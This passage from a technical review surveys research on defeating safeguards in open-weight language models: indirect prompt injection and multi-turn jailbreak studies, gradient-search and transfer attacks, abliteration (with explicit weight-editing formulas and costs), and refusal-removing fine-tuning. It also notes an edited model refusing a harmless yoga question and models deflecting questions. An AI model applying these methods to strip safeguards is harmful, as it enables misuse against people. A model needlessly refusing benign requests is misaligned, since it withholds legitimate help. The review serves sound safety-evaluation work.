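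Real judges can be worse. In tests on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that the judge caught every real success, but only 52.3% of the attacks it approved had worked. An answer can also break the rules but be of little use. Zhang and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to comply with 67 of 100 harmful tasks, but only 24 of those answers gave operationally useful detail. Gemma-2-9B complied with 15 tasks and gave useful detail on 1.

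Extra attempts are also less useful when each one involves somebody else's system. A person with a local model can generate thousands of phishing emails in private, but sending them gives the recipients thousands of chances to notice the attack. The same applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that another person's AI agent will read.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout. At 0.5%, an attacker would need about 200 attempts for each success, and on a live system the failures could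 alert the target. The participants faced no such risk, and they could see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't.

### Cisco's multi-turn tests

Most of the results so far come from single requests. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study by the technology company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared single requests with longer conversations on eight open-weight models. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts from a private collection, with no follow-up. For the multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the attacker's messages, adapting them to the model's replies, in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. The attacks covered 96 harmful aims and used five strategies, such as escalating gradually or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts.

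| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

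The average rose from 13.11% to 64.21%. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times.

Testing only isolated prompts clearly misses a lot, but we can't tell from the study how much of the increase comes from the conversation itself, because 5 to 10 turns also give the attacker more chances. If every single-turn attempt had a 13.11% chance of success, 5 independent attempts would succeed about 50% of the time and 10 about 75%. The multi-turn average falls between these figures, but the comparison is rough because turns are not independent attempts and prompts vary in difficulty. Repeating the single-turn prompts would have helped to separate the two effects. Cisco did not do this, but lists it as future work.

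Other parts of the design also call for caution. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, both conducted the conversations and scored them. Cisco reports 499 conversations "across all models", which would mean about 62 per model. A rate of 92.78% is impossible with that number, so the 499 probably applies to each model. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma-3-1B is also by far the smallest model in the group and may have been less able to do what the attacker wanted. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems and recommends such products in the study.

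The study queried models through APIs or local copies but doesn't report which method it used for each. In both cases, the attacker sent only messages, without prefilling, altering templates, or changing the weights or internal activations. The test therefore underestimates what someone with the weights could do.

These omissions can affect the quality of harmful answers as well as their number. Struppek and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare two sets of answers, one obtained by prefilling and the other from copies of the models altered to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 preferred the altered copies' answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models, but it preferred the prefilled answers in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B.

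### Gradient-guided search and transfer to guarded services

A tester who has the weights can also automate the search for jailbreaks using gradients. A program attaches a string of text to a harmful request and measures how probable an agreeing reply becomes. It then calculates a gradient, which estimates how changing each part of the string would affect that probability. It uses this estimate to swap in a promising replacement, then repeats. A tester can't get these gradients from an API that returns only text.

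Gradients have helped less than one might expect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared a gradient-guided search with a language model that wrote and revised attacks in ordinary English, without using the weights. Against Qwen3-4B, the gradient search succeeded 23.0% of the time and the language model 44.6%. On two of the four groups of tasks, the gradient search succeeded 25% of the time, while a version that replaced the gradients with random choices succeeded about 33% of the time. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) likewise found that a basic random search did about as well as a gradient search on Llama 2, at 42% and 45%. The random search still needed the model's word probabilities, which many APIs withhold. Much of the advantage of a local copy may therefore come from cheap, private trials with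 detailed feedback.

An attacker can develop a prompt on a local model and then try it on a guarded service. This method, called transfer, works best between related models. In the same prompt-injection tests, strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Image attacks developed on a small open model also transferred poorly in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). The success rate on GPT-5 went from 24% without the attack to 26% with it, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%.

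Nurlanov and colleagues had much more success against older services. They searched for strings on several open models at once, which favours strings that do not depend on one model's peculiarities. Their success rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo, partly because they allowed up to 20 strings per request. The low figures on newer services come from attacks built on a single small model, and a search across several large, current open models might do better.

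Transfer also depends on direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings developed on a model with stronger safety training worked better on a weaker one than the reverse. The human-written attacks collected by Dziemian and colleagues show the same pattern. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack found on a well-defended API is therefore more likely to work on an open-weight model than one found on an open-weight model is to work on the API.

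*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes transfer to similarity in how two models represent text internally, and reports that weak judges greatly overstate how often jailbreaks transfer. Similarity is greatest when a company builds its service on an open-weight model. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), a string found on one defended Llama model worked 63.9% of the time on a closely related model, while strings from Mistral and Qwen models never worked. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a base model's internal activations to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would work on a version fine-tuned by someone else, so keeping the fine-tuned weights private gives less protection when the attacker can download the base model.

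### Faults in a local set-up

The controls that let a local tester get past refusals can also distort the results if used incorrectly. A mistake may weaken refusals, which makes the model look less safe than it is, or damage its abilities, which makes it look less dangerous than it is.

A wrong chat template can make the model answer requests it would normally refuse, or produce rambling text that a judge counts as harmless. Sometimes no suitable template exists. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* could not run one of its attacks on Gemma3-4B because it found no compatible template that supported tools.

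Limited hardware often forces testers to store the weights at lower numerical precision. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they fill about 1,340 gigabytes and would need ten of the 144-gigabyte processors used in those prompt-injection tests. At 4 bits, they fill about 336 gigabytes and fit on three. Struppek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking at 4 bits, and GLM-4.7 and the largest Llama 3 model at 8. Rounding can change a model's answers, but they did not compare precisions, so we can't tell from their study whether it affected the refusals. Where the developer itself publishes a low-precision version, that is the right one to test.

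Switching off a model's reasoning can make attacks much more successful. GPT-OSS-120B complied with 25% of requests when openings were placed in its reasoning, but with at least 99% when Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer. The second method also lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. A tester who measured dangerous capability this way could therefore badly underestimate it on tasks that need reasoning. In the transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% on Kimi K2 Thinking, but Moonshot publishes these as separate models, so reasoning may not be the only difference.

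Low output limits cut answers short, so a judge may mark a detailed answer as incomplete. Struppek and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments) for harmful requests, and many answers produced by openings tailored to GPT-OSS-120B reached that limit.

If the full model is too large for the available hardware, a tester may use a smaller one from the same family. The smaller model is a poor guide to the full model's capability, and it can also mislead about safeguards. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, prefilling worked better on the larger versions, so a test of the smallest would have made the family look safer than it was. Before relying on any local safety result, a tester can run an ordinary benchmark and compare the score with the developer's published figure. A much lower score suggests a fault in the set-up, but a matching score does not prove that refusals are intact.

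## Removing refusal by editing a model's internal activity

Someone who has a model's weights can change the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer, without changing the prompt. In many chat models, a simple edit of this kind removes most refusals with little loss of other abilities. It requires no further training, unlike fine-tuning, the other common way to remove refusals.

### Activations and the residual stream

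For each token of text, a model keeps a list of activations called the residual stream. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the list has 3,584 numbers. It starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

Mathematically, the list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further the arrow extends in the direction for positive sentiment, the larger the part that sentiment plays in the calculation.

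### Finding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

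This gave a candidate vector for each layer. The researchers kept the one that best removed refusals when deleted and best caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

Dividing r by its own length gives the unit vector r̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1. For any activation x, the dot product r̂·x measures how far x extends in that direction. Subtracting that part removes it:

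x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

In a two-dimensional example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r̂·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of r̂ and x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x′ has no component in the refusal direction. In a real model, the operation removes one dimension out of thousands.

A tester can apply this formula to every activation while the model runs, or write the same projection into the weights once. For each matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, the edited version is:

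W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

This projects each column of W in the same way, so a column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). Every output of the edited W is a weighted sum of these columns, so no output has a component along r̂. Once every matrix that adds to the residual stream is edited, the running total has no component along r̂ either. The two versions give the same answers, but the second produces an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run. This weight edit became known as abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

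### Results on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the refusal direction made the models refuse less often and produce text that a separate classifier rated unsafe.

They also measured attack success on 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench, for the six of their models that an earlier HarmBench study had covered:

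| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because further tests suggested that the two families also respond differently to system prompts in general. The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone running the model locally can omit the system prompt.

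The edit had little effect on most ordinary benchmarks. For the largest model in each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracies and stereotypes. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing.

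In the reverse test, they added r to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal and is not merely correlated with it. They don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing with a simple meaning.

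The refusal direction also helps explain why some jailbreak prompts work. In Qwen 1.8B, adding a particular string of text to harmful requests defeated refusals and suppressed the refusal direction to roughly the level seen with harmless requests. A random string of the same length did not suppress the direction. The analysis covered only one jailbreak string on one small model, but it suggests that a prompt and an edit to the weights can disable the same mechanism.

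### One direction or several

Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that remove refusals when deleted and cause them when added, and they found cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights, so a two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although directions in the larger cones worked less reliably.

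Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. Removing one of them from a vector does not change the vector's component along the other, but later layers then calculate from the altered vector. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions passed, each less effective than the one found before it, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the mean-difference direction. Every search used the same target answers, so the searches may have missed mechanisms that would produce different answers.

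Removing the directions found by gradient search also did less damage. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the gradient-search direction removed, compared with 52.8 with the mean-difference direction removed. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with gradient search.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned harm, and others requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or based on the idea that it has a body. They computed a direction for each kind and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

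Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusal. Removing the safety direction was more selective. It sharply reduced safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the other categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reduced refusals in every category.

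These results qualify the single-direction claim, but abliteration is no less of a concern. An attacker can often remove most of the refusals that protect against misuse by editing out just one direction.

Recognizing harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it, as summarized in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026). *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) also summarizes this work, and reports that jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still recognize that a request is harmful, which could be one reason abliterated models often add warnings to their answers.

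### Failed edits and topic-matched comparisons

The choice of harmless instructions affects r. If the harmful instructions are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, r will capture the difference in topic as well as the difference in refusal. Comparing harmful and harmless instructions about the same topic should give a purer refusal direction.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested directions from topic-matched comparisons on Qwen 3.5 2B and found that they didn't work. The original model refused all 10 test requests. Editing any one of six layers with directions from unmatched comparisons removed all 10 refusals, while no edit with directions from topic-matched comparisons removed more than one.

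Petrov argues that matching cancels most of the difference and leaves a vector too short to have an effect. This explanation is incomplete if the edit uses the projection formula above, because dividing r by its length makes its original length irrelevant. A short difference could still point in the wrong direction, since random variation would make up more of it. The experiment is very small, and the model's architecture differs from those in most earlier work. Still, it shows that a failed edit is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a tester who had tried only topic-matched comparisons would have concluded that this model resisted abliteration.

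### Whether newer models are harder to abliterate

Developers could make newer models more resistant to such edits, and one toolmaker reports that removing a refusal direction often fails on the latest models. He recommends his own method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which adjusts selected weight matrices without looking for a refusal direction. It makes the matrices' outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless prompts, while keeping the outputs on harmless prompts unchanged.

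In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested the claim on an older and a newer model (22 to 32 billion parameters) from each of four families, and on a pair of smaller Qwen models. He edited each model with ARA and with three direction-based methods (four for the small pair). Each method had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far the edit could shift the first word of the model's replies to harmless prompts. He then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to count how many of 972 new harmful requests each edited model still refused.

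The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive figure means the newer model refused more often.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based methods (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
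| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, fits the toolmaker's claim best. All three direction-based methods left more refusals on the newer OLMo model than on the older one, and with one of them the rate rose from 3.6% to 65.0%. ARA left slightly fewer on the newer model, 10.8% compared with 13.3%. On the newer Qwen model, by contrast, ARA lost more effectiveness than the direction-based methods did. That result may partly reflect an unlucky run, since Young's ARA-edited version refused 40.4% of the requests and someone else's refused 26.4%.

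Some of the differences existed before the editing. Before editing, the newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor, but after direction-based editing it refused slightly less, so the editing reduced its refusals more. In the large Qwen pair, the increase after direction-based editing was smaller than the difference between the unedited models.

The average for Gemma is misleading in two ways. First, it includes a failed edit. Subtracting the mean-difference direction left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of requests, compared with 89.3% before. Without that method, the average change is −1.1 points. Second, the increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled himself. On those, the newer model refused 49.3 points more after direction-based editing, while on the public test sets it refused 6.8 points less.

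The search for a good edit is also partly random, so results can vary between runs. When Young repeated the search for the two small models, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point difference after ARA disappeared in the second run. He edited each larger model only once per method, so he had to assume that their results would vary by a similar amount. He modelled that variation in two ways, and each time the only change in the table that clearly exceeded it was the 36.9-point rise for OLMo.

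Even the OLMo result shows only that the model resisted particular methods over a limited number of attempts. Young's best edit of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 10.8% of the requests, but an edited version that someone had already published refused only 0.7%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 14.0% and 1.4%. Both public versions had average benchmark scores within one point of the originals. A typical direction-based search took Young 18 minutes on one high-end processor, and an ARA search took 81 minutes, so an attacker could make many more attempts than he did.

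Architecture may explain some of the apparent resistance. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of the edited matrices before adding it to the residual stream. Rescaling can reintroduce part of the direction that the edit removed, so the weight edit is no longer equivalent to removing the direction from the activations. Correcting one method for this lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate by 19.9 points but reduced its average benchmark performance by 21.4 points. The same correction left most of the gap between the two OLMo models.

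In the study, Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the requests before editing and Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3%. After ARA, Qwen still refused 40.4% and Gemma only 0.6%. Refusal tests of the unedited models, whether through an API or on a local copy, would not have shown this difference. The study does not establish whether abliteration is getting harder in general.

### How much abliteration damages a model

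Young's 2025 study compared four public abliteration tools on models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. One tool ran on all 16 models, and he reported refusal counts after using it on eight of them. These eight models still refused between 2 (Zephyr-7B) and 54 (StableLM-2-12B) of every 100 harmful requests. Zephyr's developers had not trained it with safety in mind, so it probably had fewer refusals to remove.

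The models damaged most, as measured by the change in their word probabilities on harmless prompts, also tended to keep the most refusals. Results also depend heavily on the procedure. Qwen2.5-7B kept 42 refusals per 100 in the 2025 study, whereas in Young's 2026 study it refused between 4.7% and 52.6% of requests, depending on the method. The studies used different test requests and counted refusals differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

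The tools differed most in their effect on mathematics. Before editing, Yi-1.5-9B scored 70.89% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its score fell to 52.08% with a tool that searched automatically for a good edit, but was 72.40% with a tool that made a single pass, within the margin of error of the original score. Mistral-7B's score changed by less than a percentage point with each of the three tools tested. An abliterated model used to measure dangerous capabilities therefore needs the same benchmark check as any other local set-up.

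Damage was usually smaller in the 2026 study. Across 42 edited models, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. All but one of these models also refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the original, which helps explain why people with no harmful purpose might want an abliterated model.

### Refusal, deflection and usable help

A model that no longer refuses may still not help. It may give a useless answer, or it may deflect by changing the subject or discussing the request only in general terms. If a measure checks only for refusals, both count as successful attacks.

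Khindkar and Povarova observed deflection in Gemma-2-9B. They asked it about its own hidden instructions, then switched off internal features associated with refusing such questions. Software that looks for typical refusal phrases found that refusals fell from 100% to 35%. A language model acting as judge found a much smaller change:

| Response to questions about hidden instructions | Before | After |
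|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, and the judge's rating of how far the model complied hardly changed. The test used only 20 questions, so each one accounts for 5 percentage points. Deflection was less common with 20 harmful requests and the features associated with refusing them. The judge found that 70% of the answers were still refusals, 5% were deflections and 25% were neither.

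Phrase matching can also mistake answers for refusals, because abliterated models often answer a question and include a disclaimer. In Young's 2025 study, it counted 72.2% of 900 responses as non-refusals, whereas a trained classifier counted 95.7%. The study's refusal counts for the eight models came from phrase matching, so they probably overstate how often the models still refused.

The 2026 study found a less consistent pattern. Over the first 100 tokens of each answer, phrase matching and WildGuard agreed on average but typically differed by 7 points on a given model. Over the full answers, phrase matching counted 39.9% as refusals and WildGuard 31.5%, mainly because of warnings later in the text. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.39 for the edited ones. Two language-model judges agreed much more closely, at 0.82, but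 they may share the same mistakes. No one checked the labels by hand, so the study can't show which measure was right. Young recommends that people label a sample of the answers on which automatic judges disagree and a smaller sample of those on which they agree.

Another classifier rated 75.1% of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful. The remaining quarter may have been evasive, harmless or too poor to count. A harmful rating does not establish that an answer would work. About two-thirds of the non-refusals across all the edited models also hit the output limit before finishing.

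Some studies have measured competence separately from compliance. Young cites work by David and Gervais in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. He also cites Carleo and colleagues, who found that abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but that model size limited their success.

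## Removing refusal by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on answers that comply with harmful requests can remove most of its refusals within a few weight updates. Fine-tuning on only harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so people who adapt a model for ordinary work may remove its safeguards by accident.

### What a few training steps do

During fine-tuning, the software adjusts the weights to make each example answer more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it tries to reduce this quantity:

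loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

A token adds a lot to the loss when the model assigns it a low probability. In one gradient step, the software calculates how each weight affects the loss over a batch of examples, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

If a model with refusal training gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001, that word adds 6.9 to the loss. Once the answer is under way, the rest is fairly easy to predict, and a later word with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. Much of the training signal therefore comes from the opening.

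In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and tested it on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of the answers, and fine-tuning changed the model's probabilities for those tokens most.

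They argue that refusal training is shallow. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂…hₙ | x, h₁)

The chance that a model fully answers a harmful request is the chance that it starts to comply multiplied by the chance that it continues once it has started. Refusal training can make a full answer very unlikely by reducing only the chance of starting, while the chance of continuing may stay almost as high as before. Prefilling bypasses the first step by supplying the opening of the answer, and fine-tuning raises the chance of starting again.

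Qi and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7B with no refusal training and began its responses with the first words of a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. They also altered the fine-tuning procedure to penalize large changes in the first five tokens of a response. After training on the harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the opening of a response matters. However, the altered procedure helps only when the provider runs the training, because someone who has the weights can use the ordinary procedure.

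### What LoRA changes about the cost

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the software has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight it trains. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This lets people with modest hardware fine-tune large models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper than full fine-tuning and as needing less data, although full fine-tuning may give better results.

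Xiangyu Qi and others showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten suitable examples could be enough to make a model answer harmful questions, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) recount in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. That year, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to read and answer harmful requests in a cipher, which hid them from content filters.

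### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The examples included no harmful content and no refusals. The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

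| Model and method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before, and after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2% |

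Extra refusal training beforehand gave little protection. Llama versions that initially gave no unsafe answers gave them 59.6% or 85.7% of the time after full fine-tuning on the 100 examples.

Llama also lost a fifth of its MMLU score, so its result partly reflects harsh training. Qwen's score fell much less, but the model still became far less safe, so general damage can't fully explain the loss of safety. LoRA did far less harm with 100 examples, but the two methods used different training settings, so LoRA may not explain the whole difference.

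The effect of fine-tuning on refusal also depends on the task. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training it on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. Neither task changed the rate much for Gemma-1.1-7B.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Qi and colleagues suggest that the opening words of the response play a part here too. Responses in ordinary training examples nearly always begin with help, so the model may become more likely to begin that way whatever the request.

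Another explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that showed the least of this overlap. With one selection method, the Llama model then gave 52.7% unsafe answers, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. With another method, the figure was 66.7%, and one of the versions with extra refusal training gave more unsafe answers after training on the selected examples than on random ones. Overlap with harmful examples therefore seems to affect how badly refusals erode, but they can erode even when there is little overlap.

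Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins, they restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it appears, because the model calculates its word probabilities directly from those activations. Copying them would restore most of the preference wherever in the model the damage had occurred.

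They also found that starting the reply with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They take this to mean that the model's representation of harm survived. However, Qi and colleagues got a similar effect from a model that had never had refusal training, so a refusal opening can work without any surviving safety training. The speed of repair is more persuasive evidence, since ten examples of refusals brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example training.

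Two other papers locate the damage deeper in the model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the cone of refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B during training on ten harmful examples. The cone itself moved, and harmful requests activated it less and less. This doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, who used harmless examples. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses training on unrelated tasks mathematically. The first steps may avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss can bend later steps towards them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the model and the task, safety must then degrade.

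Whichever explanation is right, a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how a fine-tuned version will behave, even if the fine-tuning had an innocent purpose. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model needs to retest its refusals.

### TamperBench

Studies of fine-tuning attacks have used different models, training settings and measures of harm, which makes them hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks.

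Two of the nine attacks imitate accidents by fine-tuning on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. Six use harmful data. The last, an embedding attack, alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

Three of the six harmful attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. The attacker adds the same kind of wording to every harmful request in the training data and to the requests later sent to the fine-tuned model. This in effect trains the model to comply with one particular jailbreak. In the "competing objectives" form, the added wording exploits the model's training to be helpful.

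Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which an automated judge checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing its answer is. Scores run from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a maximally useful one. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score that met this condition:

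MMLU-Pro score after the attack ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro score before the attack

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The condition models an attacker who wants a compliant model that still works.

All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case score (the highest that any attack achieved on it) above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The table gives the average score across models for the six attacks that used harmful data.

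| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
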